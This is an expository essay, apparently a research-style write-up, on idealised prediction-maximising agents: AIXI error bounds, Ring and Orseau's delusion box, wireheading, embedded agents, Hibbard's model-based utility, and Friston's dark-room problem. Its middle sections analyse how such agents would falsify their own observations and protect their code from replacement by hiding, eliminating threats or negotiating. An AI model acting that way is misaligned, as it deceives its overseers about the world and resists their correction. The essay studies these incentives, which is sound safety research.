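The orbit experiments and the compression argument are consistent once we consider which predictions the score covers. Suppose, for illustration, that a program which fits ellipses takes 200 bits and a program which calculates forces and follows their effects takes 300. Both predict the orbits of a single planet round a single sun equally well. The ellipse program then has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the force program, and this ratio stays the same however many such orbits the predictor sees.

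The ellipse program's 100-bit lead shrinks when the predictor has to handle something other than a simple orbit, such as a rocket firing its engine or a second star passing close by. The force program can still predict these motions, but the ellipse program can't. If the ellipse program's surprise is 10 bits greater in each such case, the two draw level after ten cases, and after twenty the force program leads by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The same reward for prediction can therefore favour either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces, depending only on which observations are scored.

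Liu and colleagues speculate that a predictor can cope with cases radically unlike its training data only if it grasps the mechanism. This is plausible, and the spring with its eleventh weight is a small example. But an agent has a reason to prepare for such cases only if it expects to meet them. A score that covered every experiment anyone could run would greatly reward finding a general law, but one that covers only what the agent expects to observe rewards whatever is accurate there, whether that is a law, an ellipse or a set of habits that happen to work.

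The agents in this literature have the second kind of score, because their utility depends on the history, which contains only the experiments that somebody actually ran. A passive predictor has no control over which experiments those are, and it may need general laws to predict well in a sufficiently varied world. An agent that can act has some control over what it will observe. If its utility is accuracy alone, it gains nothing by seeking out the rocket or the passing star when it can observe an easily predicted orbit instead.

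## The prediction-seeking agent

An obvious way to build an agent whose only goal is accuracy is to reward an unmodified AIXI for every correct guess. Hutter analysed this arrangement about a decade before Ring and Orseau defined their agent. Good predictions are much harder to guarantee from such an agent than from a passive predictor, and the reasons help explain how Ring and Orseau's definition differs.

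### Paying AIXI for correct guesses

In the earlier example of the lamp across the street, the machine cannot affect the lamp. Each minute, AIXI's action is to guess "on" or "off", and the environment returns a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. AIXI needs no other observation, since a reward of 0 after the guess "on" implies that the lamp was off.

Under this encoding, an agent that knows the true probabilities makes the same guesses as an informed passive predictor. Its guess affects neither the lamp nor what it will find out, so whatever its horizon, it does best by naming the more probable state each minute.

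AIXI does not know the probabilities, and its hypotheses are more varied than Solomonoff's. Each hypothesis is a program that takes guesses as input and returns rewards by any rule. Some of these programs reward every guess, some reward none, and some reward "on" in even minutes and "off" in odd ones. AIXI has to learn from experience both what the lamp does and that right guesses bring rewards.

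Hutter proved an error bound only for a restricted case, in which the lamp follows a computable sequence $z$ without randomness and AIXI looks no further than the next reward. He published it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Up to constants that depend on the universal machine, the bounds on the total number of wrong guesses are

$$E_{\text{passive}}\le K(z),\qquad E_{\text{AIXI}}\le 2^{K(z)}.$$

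| Complexity of the sequence | Limit for the passive predictor | Limit for AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 errors | about 1,000 errors |
| 20 bits | 20 errors | about 1 million errors |
| 100 bits | 100 errors | about 10³⁰ errors |

The difference comes from how much weight a wrong guess eliminates. Each wrong guess by a passive predictor eliminates programs with at least half the remaining weight, because its probabilities for "on" and "off" add up to 1.

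AIXI compares the probability of a reward after guessing "on" with the probability after guessing "off". These probabilities need not add up to 1, because some programs reward both guesses and some reward neither. Suppose programs with 2 per cent of the remaining weight reward "on" and programs with 1 per cent reward "off". AIXI guesses "on", gets no reward, and eliminates only the programs that make up that 2 per cent.

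Each error still eliminates programs with some minimum combined weight. The true program always rewards the right guess, so the programs that reward the right guess have a combined starting weight of at least 2 to the power −*K*(*z*). AIXI guesses wrongly only if the programs that reward the wrong guess weigh at least as much. The error eliminates those programs, and since all the starting weights add up to at most 1, AIXI can make at most 2 to the power *K*(*z*) errors.

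Hutter doubted that AIXI was this bad. He had a "strong feeling" that a bound proportional to *K*(*z*) exists, though he said his arguments for it were weak, and he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than such a bound would allow. In 2009 he still listed it as an open question whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's scheme.

### Heaven and hell

In tasks other than guessing a sequence, an exponential number of errors can be unavoidable. Hutter considers environments in which a single action earns a reward and all others earn nothing. A lock with 1,000 combinations is an example. Naming the right combination takes about 10 bits, but each failure rules out only one combination, so whatever order an agent tries them in, there is some lock that it will open only after 999 failures.

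The lock eventually opens, but in HeavenHell, another of Hutter's examples, the agent cannot recover from its first mistake. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and there are two possible worlds. In one, starting with action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1 whatever the agent does afterwards, and starting with action 0 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects.

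An agent that knows which world it is in collects *m* points in *m* cycles. An agent that does not know must choose before seeing anything, and whichever action it picks, there is a world in which it collects nothing. If it tosses a coin, it loses *m*/2 points on average in either world. A few bits are enough to describe either world, but the loss grows without limit as *m* increases. Therefore no bound that depends only on the complexity of the environment can hold for every acting agent, although such a bound does hold for passive prediction of a source without randomness. A passive predictor loses one point for a wrong guess, but it then sees the right answer, and its guess does not affect the next observation.

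An agent that earns points for correct predictions can lose points because of where it is. Suppose a machine has to go through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. One door leads to a room where the lamp is always on, and the other to a room where a fair coin decides the lamp's state each minute. A machine that knows which room is which can choose the first and predict all *m* lamp readings. A machine that enters the second predicts only about *m*/2 of them, and better reasoning about the lamp will not raise its score, because nobody could predict the coin any better.

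### Ring and Orseau's definition

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from AIXI but let the utility function be something other than a reward from the environment. Besides its possible actions and observations, their agent consists of a utility function $u$, a horizon function $w$ and a prior $\rho$, which gives a starting weight to each program that might be the environment. For the history so far $h$, of length $|h|$, let $t=|h|+1$ be the number of the coming cycle. The agent's choice then follows from three equations:

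$$a_t=\arg\max_a v_t(ha),$$

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),$$

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha).$$

This is the same backward calculation as for the machine with the loose wire, except that utility now accrues at every step within the horizon and the agent uses its own beliefs ρ instead of the true probabilities μ. If several actions tie for the highest value, the agent takes the first in a fixed order.

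Ring and Orseau define four agents in this way, which differ only in $u$ and $w$. The prediction-seeking agent's prediction is the observation that it considers most likely, and its utility is 1 if that observation arrives:

$$\hat o=\arg\max_o \rho(o\mid ha),\qquad u(hao)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o=\hat o,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ring and Orseau write the prediction as depending on the history. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, states explicitly that it also depends on the action just chosen. The prediction must account for this action because a machine that ignored its own press of the repair button would predict "on" for the minute in which pressing turns the lamp off.

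The horizon function $w(t,k)$ is 1 when $k-t\le m$ and 0 otherwise, for some constant *m*. With *m* = 9, the agent counts its correct predictions over the next ten observations, and this window moves forward at each time step.

Ring and Orseau suggest using Solomonoff's prior, which makes the agent as impossible to run as AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function, which roughly means that what happens in the far future must make very little difference to the function's value. A count of correct predictions up to a fixed horizon meets that condition.

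This agent differs in two ways from an AIXI agent that is rewarded for correct guesses. Its predictions come directly from ρ rather than from its actions, so its actions are free for things like pressing buttons or walking through doors. It also does not need to learn that correct predictions are valuable, because its utility function already specifies this.

As a result, each error again eliminates at least half the remaining weight. Ring and Orseau put the number of errors in an environment *q* at about −log ρ(*q*). If *q* is a deterministic 100-bit program, the agent makes at most about 100 errors in its lifetime, whatever it does.

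The example of the two doors does not contradict this. The limit on errors is useless for coin flips because, for a typical record of a million flips, it is about a million errors.

Putting the utility into the middle equation shows what the agent looks for. Only one observation earns the next point, and it is by definition the one with the highest probability, so the expected utility of the next step is

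$$\max_o \rho(o\mid ha).$$

The prediction-seeking agent scores each time step by its confidence in its own best guess. For each action, it adds up the confidence it expects to have at each step within its horizon, and it takes the action with the largest total. A minute in front of a lamp it believes is on with probability 0.7 counts for 0.7, and a minute in front of a lamp whose state it is certain of counts for 1.

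### The informed variant

Ring and Orseau also define an informed variant of each agent, which knows the true environment. They obtain it by replacing ρ with μ in the middle equation, where μ now gives all its weight to the true program. For the prediction-seeking agent, they make this change only in that equation, so the informed variant plans with μ but still predicts with ρ.

The informed variant uses μ to choose its actions but is scored on the predictions its prior would have made. Scoring it on predictions made with μ would make the comparison uninformative. Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, so those predictions would always be right and all actions would tie. Because the prior can be wrong, the variant can use μ to calculate where its predictions will fail and choose the actions that lead to the fewest errors.

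The informed variant is a standard for the learning agent, which Ring and Orseau expect to approach it over time, "as for AIXI". That expectation is too optimistic for AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's performance depends on its universal prior, and that with a bad prior it never comes to act optimally.

A prediction-seeking agent could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it watches a lamp that it can predict 70 per cent of the time, next to a one-way door that it has never opened. Behind the door is a lamp that is always on, so the informed variant would go through at once. But this agent's prior gives 99 per cent to a lamp that follows a fair coin and 1 per cent to one that is always on. It expects 0.7 correct predictions a minute if it stays. If it goes through, it expects 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.505, in the first minute and hardly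 more later. The agent therefore stays, and watching the first lamp never gives it any evidence about the second.

The usual remedy for AIXI is to add some exploration. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. A prediction-seeking agent that did this would eventually open the door. It would do so despite expecting this to lower its accuracy, so it would no longer be purely a prediction-maximising agent.

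### Three rooms

This agent's preferences are clearest when it knows what each choice offers. Suppose it can enter one of three rooms, each with a lamp, and will stay there. Its horizon is ten readings.

In the coin room, a fair coin decides the lamp's state each minute. In the pattern room, the lamp repeats a sequence of six states forever. The agent knows this but not the sequence, and it considers all 64 possibilities equally likely. In the constant room, the lamp is always on, and the agent knows this.

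In the coin room, the agent expects to predict 5 of the 10 readings correctly. In the pattern room, the first 6 readings are no easier to predict than coin flips, so it expects 3 errors while it learns the sequence. It then predicts the remaining 4 correctly, for an expected total of 7. In the constant room, it predicts all 10 correctly.

Below are the expected numbers of correct predictions for other horizons, to check whether the constant room wins only because ten readings are too few for the agent to benefit from learning.

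| Horizon in readings | Coin room | Pattern room | Constant room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 999,997 | 1,000,000 |

A longer horizon gives the agent a strong reason to prefer the pattern room to the coin room, and in that sense it values a law it can learn. But it never recovers the points it loses to the three errors it makes while learning. Every reading in the constant room earns one point, the maximum, so the constant room scores highest at every horizon. This is also true if the agent gives later readings less weight than earlier ones.

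The ranking does not depend on counting errors either. Over ten readings the expected log penalty is 0 bits in the constant room, 6 in the pattern room and 10 in the coin room. (The objection that an agent which minimises surprise should look for a dark room starts from the same observation, and an agent with a delusion box can make any room constant by rewriting what it sees.)

The agent prefers the constant room to the pattern room only because it would make mistakes while learning the pattern. Once it knows the sequence, it earns a point for every reading in either room, and the arbitrary order in which the actions are listed breaks the tie. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) proves a general result of this kind for Solomonoff's predictor. The complexity of the source given everything observed so far, plus a small term for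 the length of the record, limits the predictor's future errors. Once the predictor knows a complicated source, it therefore predicts it about as well as a simple one.

The example relies on the constant room being perfectly predictable. Suppose instead that the best refuge is a room where the lamp fails unpredictably in 1 per cent of minutes. Over ten readings the agent still does better there, with 9.9 expected correct predictions against 7 in the pattern room. But in the refuge it keeps making an average of 0.01 errors per reading, while in the pattern room it expects 3 errors as it learns the pattern and none afterwards. At any horizon beyond 300 readings it therefore prefers to learn the pattern. Over 1,000 readings it expects 997 correct predictions in the pattern room and 990 in the refuge. A far-sighted agent in a world where everything is slightly noisy would therefore have some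 reason to look for exact laws. It would lose that reason as soon as it found a place with no noise, or one where it already knew the law.

### When the agent would experiment

Now suppose that the agent cannot leave the coin room and has to watch the lamp from minute 2 to minute 11. In those ten minutes, the lamp follows coin tosses that somebody has already made and recorded on a card. Without the card, the ten readings look like coin flips to the agent. In minute 1, it can either watch the lamp, which follows an ordinary toss in that minute, or read the card.

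If the agent reads the card, it will almost certainly make an error. It has to predict the whole observation, and the card can show any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so its guess is wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024.

| Choice in minute 1 | Errors in minute 1 | Errors in minutes 2 to 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the lamp | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Read the card | about 1 | 0 | about 1 |

The agent would expect half an error from watching the lamp anyway, so the test adds only about 0.5 expected errors. Without the test, the agent expects 5 errors in the ten minutes it cannot avoid. That is more than the test adds, so it reads the card.

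Ring and Orseau's equations contain no term for curiosity, and the agent doesn't need one here. It considers how well it would predict after seeing each thing the card might show, and averages over those cases. It does need to look ahead, because with a horizon of one minute it would watch the lamp. A two-minute horizon is enough to make the card better, though only by about a thousandth of an error.

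The test adds so few errors partly because each observation counts as at most one error in this agent's score, however much information it carries. Chernov and colleagues give the extreme example of a sequence that repeats the same picture. If the picture has 512 by 512 pixels and each pixel can be any of over 16 million colours, its complexity can be about 6.3 million bits, and the standard bound would permit about that many errors. But any reasonable predictor that has seen the picture a few times will expect it again, and the bound of Chernov and colleagues limits the errors to a small number that does not grow with the picture's complexity.

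With the log penalty, the agent would have much less reason to read the card. The card would bring 10 bits of surprise and the ten readings afterwards none, for a total of 10 bits. Watching the lamp would bring 1 bit in minute 1 and 10 bits later, for a total of 11. The totals differ only because an agent that reads the card misses the ordinary toss in minute 1. If the lamp were certain to be on in that minute, both choices would total 10 bits, but an agent that counts errors would still prefer the card, with about 1 error instead of 5.

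On average, a test reduces the surprise of later observations by no more than the surprise of its own result. An agent that minimises total expected surprise therefore gains nothing from a test whose only use is to predict observations that will come anyway. It can gain from a test whose result helps it choose what to observe next.

If the agent that counts errors can walk straight into the constant room in minute 1, and can predict what it will see on the way, it expects no errors over the eleven minutes. It leaves without reading the card, even though the card is as informative as before. If the way out leads through a corridor where it has to watch three more coin flips, it expects 1.5 errors from leaving and about 1 from reading the card and staying, so it reads the card.

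The agent might also experiment to find a way out, for instance by trying a door that probably leads somewhere quieter. Ring and Orseau describe a "cruel dilemma" in a related case, where the agent needs information about its surroundings to survive but can get it only by making prediction errors. In each case, the agent accepts errors now because it expects them to prevent more errors later.

So the agent learns about the coin room only because it has to stay there. More generally, it learns only about what it cannot avoid and how to avoid everything else. It would study the weather if it had to predict an outdoor sensor's hourly readings for years. If it could easily move the sensor indoors, it would do that instead and would have no reason to learn how the weather works.

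## Falsified observations and self-preservation

An agent that moves its sensor indoors gets readings that are easier to predict but still true. An agent with more control over its equipment could leave the sensor where it is and change the readings before receiving them. Ring and Orseau consider it likely that an intelligent agent in the real world would find such a short circuit, which they model with an imaginary device called the delusion box.

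### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment contains the things the agent was meant to predict, such as the lamp and its wiring. In each cycle, the inner environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$.

The agent chooses the function. Its action has two parts, $a=\langle d,a^e\rangle$, where $d$ is a program for the box and $a^e$ is an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment. The machine with the loose wire might send the program "show 'on' whatever the sensor reads" and the action "wait". The box starts with a program that changes nothing, and the inner environment cannot read the program.

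A reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the reward, which is part of its observation. It can set the reward to the maximum and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. A prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, because it may fail to predict any part it leaves unchanged. Ring and Orseau therefore think human drug use resembles the behaviour of the prediction-seeking agent more than that of the reward-seeking agent, which still receives information about the world.

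The delusion box is also similar to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the analogy precise for agents with a reward signal, but not for agents without one.

### Ten errors or a thousand

Ring and Orseau argue in their Statement 3 that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box. They start from the earlier estimate that the agent makes about −log ρ(*q*) errors in an environment *q*.

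Suppose the true environment is a 1,000-bit program that specifies the lamp, the wiring, the weather and the box, and has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Many other programs also contain a box but differ about the rest. Suppose the starting weights of all the programs with a box add up to 2⁻¹⁰. Learning the true environment may then take about 1,000 errors, while learning that there is a box should take only about 10. The true environment belongs to this group, so its weight can never exceed the group's.

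Ring and Orseau argue that once programs with a box have more than half the remaining weight, the agent will immediately set the box to produce a predictable sequence. Real observations could still cause up to about 990 further errors, while a constant "on" causes none. The agent then stops learning about the inner environment, so switching the box off later would risk as many errors as switching it off now, and the agent has no reason to do it.

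The figure of 10 errors needs some care because it is an estimate for a single program, and the programs with a box make different predictions. While the box changes nothing, a program with a box predicts the same readings as an otherwise identical program without one, so an error eliminates both or neither and the agent learns nothing about the box. But when the agent asks for a particular reading, all the programs with a working box predict that it will arrive. They then count as a single hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰.

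For example, suppose all the other programs treat the lamp as a fair coin. Each time the agent asks for a reading and gets it, the odds in favour of a box double. The odds are about even after 10 such trials and about 128 to 1 after 17. The agent need not make any errors during these trials, because the reading it asked for is always slightly more probable than the other.

Ring and Orseau do not show that the agent would run these trials. They assume that it has explored enough to consider the box as probable as the argument requires. An agent whose prior assigns a high probability to unfamiliar commands causing long runs of coin flips might never try such a command, just as the agent in the earlier example never opened the door.

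The argument also requires that the agent cannot yet predict the inner environment. If the agent had already learned the whole 1,000-bit program, the box would have no advantage, just as the constant room has none once the agent knows the pattern. This exception matters little if the inner environment is as complicated as the real world or contains anything random.

### The reward-seeking agent's threshold

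For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau calculate how probable the box must be before the agent is sure to use it. Let *P*(DB) be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent uses the box, it expects at least *P*(DB), even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't, it expects at most *P*(DB) · r̄ + (1 − *P*(DB)), which allows for a perfect reward in worlds without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

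$$P(\mathrm{DB})>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an average reward of 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent. The same calculation applies to a prediction-seeking agent that is right 70 per cent of the time, because its utility also lies between 0 and 1.

The threshold is cautious because it compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If programming a box that does not exist has no effect, any positive probability that the box exists is enough to favour trying it. With a 1 per cent chance, for example, an agent that tries expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.703 correct predictions per reading, against 0.7 if it does not try.

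*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later applied the rewriting function to rewards. In its example, a chess judge issues 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the agent sees only a number that may have been altered. A designer could try to protect the judge's signal from the chess-playing agent, but a prediction-seeking agent has no separate judge, because the observation it receives determines whether its prediction was correct.

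### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agent has nothing to lose by blinding itself. Ring and Orseau then place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change the code. A device of unlimited speed outside the environment still runs it. The agent's action now has a third part, the code it proposes to run next, and its observation now includes the code the environment actually returns.

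They compare the other agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. For the prediction-seeking agent, they consider a simple case with only one possible replacement, a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and lets the real observations through the box.

While its code is intact, the agent can falsify its observations so that it predicts them perfectly. If the environment replaces that code with the simpleton, real observations return and cause prediction errors. Suppose the agent gets one point for each correct prediction over its next 1,000 observations, and could predict only half of the real ones. It gets 1,000 points if it keeps its code throughout, but only 400 + 300 = 700 if it loses its code after 400 observations. Each additional observation with its code intact adds half a point on average, so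 the agent, like the survival agent, ranks plans by how long they are likely to keep its code intact.

The prediction-seeking agent protects its code because the code keeps the box running, although its utility function has no term for survival. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might keep itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. These strategies would serve a prediction-seeking agent equally well.

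But the agent then faces the "cruel dilemma" mentioned earlier. If it sees only a constant "on", it cannot see a threat coming, and whenever it checks the real readings, it risks prediction errors.

Suppose that the agent can switch off the box for 10 readings, which adds 5 expected errors but lets it learn how to avoid any attempt to replace its code. If it leaves the box on, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose its code before the following 1,000 readings and make 500 errors in them. Leaving the box on adds 50 expected errors, so the agent switches it off. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, leaving the box on adds 2.5 expected errors, so the agent leaves it on. The survival agent would switch the box off in both cases, because errors do not affect its utility. The two agents therefore differ only when the danger is slight.

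Ring and Orseau claim less about the prediction-seeking agent than about the reward-seeking agent, which can falsify its reward and still watch for danger. They argue in a numbered statement that, under similar restrictions, the best reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the best survival agent. They say only that the prediction-seeking agent will behave similarly, and they say this only about the variant that already knows the true environment. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are not rigorous proofs.

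Even the survival agent does not learn everything that might protect it. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this rule probable enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the rule has since changed.

### Death and the sign of the score

In this model the readings continue after the environment replaces the agent's code, but death can also mean that the readings stop. Because some programs stop printing, the mixture's probabilities for the next reading can add up to less than 1. If the mixture assigns 0.6 to "on" and 0.3 to "off", one can interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that there will be no next reading.

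*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) models the death of an AIXI agent as the end of its interaction with the environment, and proves that this is equivalent to entering a state where all rewards are zero. The sign of the score therefore matters when the readings can stop. Over a fixed number of readings, an agent that earns a point for each correct prediction has the same preferences as one that loses a point for each error, but the possibility of stopping makes their preferences differ. With ten readings to go and 70 per cent accuracy, the first agent expects 7 points if it continues and the second expects −3. Both get 0 if the readings stop, so the first agent avoids death and the second prefers it. An agent that minimises its total surprise also prefers death, unless it has found a way to avoid all surprise.

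*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, rather than as death, and considers an agent that assumes the worst. For an agent that counts correct predictions, the worst outcome is never predicting correctly again, which has the same value as death. An agent that counts errors as losses would assume a long run of errors, so it would no longer see the missing probability as a relief. The paper does not independently justify this pessimism, so whether a predictor values its own continuation depends partly on a choice that the goal of accuracy does not determine.

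*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true chance. AIXI receives observations only while it is alive, so it never observes its own death and cannot learn from it.

### Embedded agents

Ring and Orseau's mortal agent is only partly inside its world, because the device that runs its code is outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares the original AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and does not think the game is computing him. The paper examines joint AIXI, a variant that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions as well as its observations.

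Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each action as the next observation, much as a delusion box does when the agent requests particular readings. They show that for some action sequences the mixture's probability for the copied symbol does not converge to 1, so this universal predictor does not always learn the rule. When they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the predictor learns this environment and every other deterministic one.

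This is only a small difficulty for Statement 3. The action sequences that cause it are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI might never produce one. An agent that seeks observations that are easy to predict can ask for "on" every time. But the result shows that even very simple learning is not guaranteed once an agent's actions are part of what it predicts.

Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 by describing an agent that consists only of bits in the environment's own computation. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) works between the two extremes and classifies the shortcuts available to partly embedded versions of AIXI.

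### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard accepts Ring and Orseau's conclusion for agents that compute utility from their observations. He proposes an agent that instead infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about how they are rather than what he currently sees, he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they are.

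One of his two worked examples amounts to a prediction objective. The agent predicts a variable one step ahead, here the state of a lamp, which takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent observes the lamp directly unless it switches on a delusion box, which lets it choose its own readings. With the box off, it can be certain on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the other, so its accuracy is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The table shows its long-run accuracy when the score depends on the reading it receives, as in Ring and Orseau's definition, and when it depends on the lamp.

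| What the agent must predict | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The reading it receives | 0.875 | 1 |
| The state of the lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With Hibbard's utility function, the agent does not keep the box on. However, it needs to look only once every four steps, just after the lamp may have changed, so having the box on during the other three steps does not lower its utility. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model has no further reason to observe.

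His function also removes the dilemma in this example. The agent must guess the lamp's state whether or not it looks, so looking can only improve its score, and it can get the information it needs for safety without making extra errors.

Hibbard proves that the agent would not change its utility function back to one that the box satisfies, because it judges the change by its current function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. But Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, so it does not cover the mortal agents above.

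### Predicting the lamp instead of the sensor

A prediction objective like Hibbard's must specify what the agent should predict. The designer cannot point to a variable in the agent's model, because the agent has not learned the model yet. Hibbard therefore uses a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent searches its model for something that fits. He admits that the search can fail and the method will not work in arbitrary environments.

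In his example the search succeeds because the lamp keeps its state between steps. If the agent switches on the box for a step or two and then switches it off, the old reading returns, so something outside the sensor must have stored it. Suppose instead that a new coin toss sets the lamp at every step. Its states while the box is on then have no effect on later readings. The simplest model would be that the reading is whatever the agent requested when the box is on, and a coin toss otherwise. This model doesn't include the lamp while the box is on, so the agent has no belief about the lamp during that time that could be right or wrong.

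Even when the description identifies the right target, the agent must still score guesses that it may never be able to check. Hibbard's function averages over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities in the agent's model, so the expected score for a guess about the lamp is the agent's own confidence in that guess. A delusion box does not raise this confidence as long as the agent understands what the box does, but an inaccurate model can raise it without improving the guesses.

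The reply has a further limit, which does not appear in Hibbard's two examples because the agent's actions there cannot affect the variable it has to predict. If the agent could stop the lamp from changing, it would do so, because a single look would then let it predict the lamp perfectly, raising its accuracy from 0.875 to 1. After that look, it would have no reason to observe the lamp again.

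## Surprise minimisation and the dark room problem

Ring and Orseau's agent is hypothetical, but Karl Friston's free-energy principle, an influential theory in neuroscience, describes living things in much the same way. It holds that organisms stay alive by keeping their surprise low over the long run. For example, a fish on a riverbank has sensations that are very uncommon for fish, and it will die unless it gets back in the water.

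*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) distinguishes several versions of the theory by scope. Friston applies it to all adaptive behaviour, including that of organisms without brains. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy (*The Predictive Mind*, 2013) applies it to everything brains do. Weaker versions cover only some of perception and movement.

Surprise here means the log penalty from the earlier sections, not the feeling. Sims repeats an example by the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a magician makes an elephant appear on stage. The audience may gasp, but the event isn't very improbable at a magic show.

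### Free energy as a bound on surprise

To calculate its surprise at an observation, an organism would have to add up the probability of that observation over every possible cause, which is usually too much work. It can instead calculate free energy, which is never less than the surprise. Let $o$ be the observation, $x$ its hidden cause, $p$ the organism's model and $q$ its current belief about the cause. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025), which extends the theory to social life, gives the standard formula:

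$$F=-\log p(o)+D\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big].$$

The first term is the surprise. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the organism's belief is from the one given by Bayes' rule. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs agree and positive otherwise.

For example, a machine might assign equal probability to a lamp's wire being sound or loose. It gives the lamp a 10 per cent chance of being off if the wire is sound and a 70 per cent chance if it is loose. It then detects that the lamp is off, which had a probability of 0.4, so its surprise is 1.32 bits. Before it updates its probabilities for the wire, its free energy is 1.92 bits. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a loose wire to 0.875, which lowers the free energy to 1.32 bits.

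No change of belief can lower it further, because the lamp was off and the model gave that a probability of 0.4. But the machine can reduce its surprise at later readings by repairing the wire. If it knows the wire is loose, the lamp will cause it an average of 0.88 bits of surprise per reading, compared with only 0.47 if it knows the wire is sound.

An agent can reduce prediction error by changing its model to fit the world or by changing the world to fit its model. The theory explains perception and learning in the first way and action in the second. On this account, a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking and needs no separate desire to drink. The prediction conflicts with what she senses, and her reflexes remove the error by moving her arm towards the glass.

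### The dark room

If organisms act only to reduce surprise, they should look for a place where nothing happens, just as the constant room was the best choice for the prediction-seeking agent. But people and animals soon find such places unbearable. The online essay *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* quotes a 2009 paper in which Friston's group reported that friends and colleagues invariably raised this objection.

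Hunger gives an agent that cares only about prediction error no reason to leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein showed this in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018). *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes his description of what he would predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on the organism's model, and a human being's model does not predict long stays in the dark. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) formalise this in *Exploration, Novelty, Surprise, and Free Energy Minimization*. An organism minimises the average surprise of its sensations given a model shaped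 by natural selection and experience, rather than the entropy of those sensations, which would be zero in a dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

For example, an animal's model might give darkness a probability of 1/1024 in any minute and divide the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. Each minute in the dark then brings 10 bits of surprise and each minute of daylight only about 3, so the animal should leave the dark room to minimise surprise, even though its surroundings will vary more in daylight.

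But the reply works only if the animal does not learn that it is in a dark room. Suppose it gives the hypothesis "from now on it will always be dark" a starting weight of just 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its total surprise in the dark can then never exceed 100 bits, however long it stays, by the bound on the log penalty of a mixture. If the daylight scenes come at random, its total surprise in daylight passes 100 bits in 34 minutes. An animal that can learn and plans an hour ahead should therefore choose the dark room, even if it starts with a strong expectation of daylight. It will stay out only if some of its expectations persist despite the evidence.

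### Are these predictions or desires?

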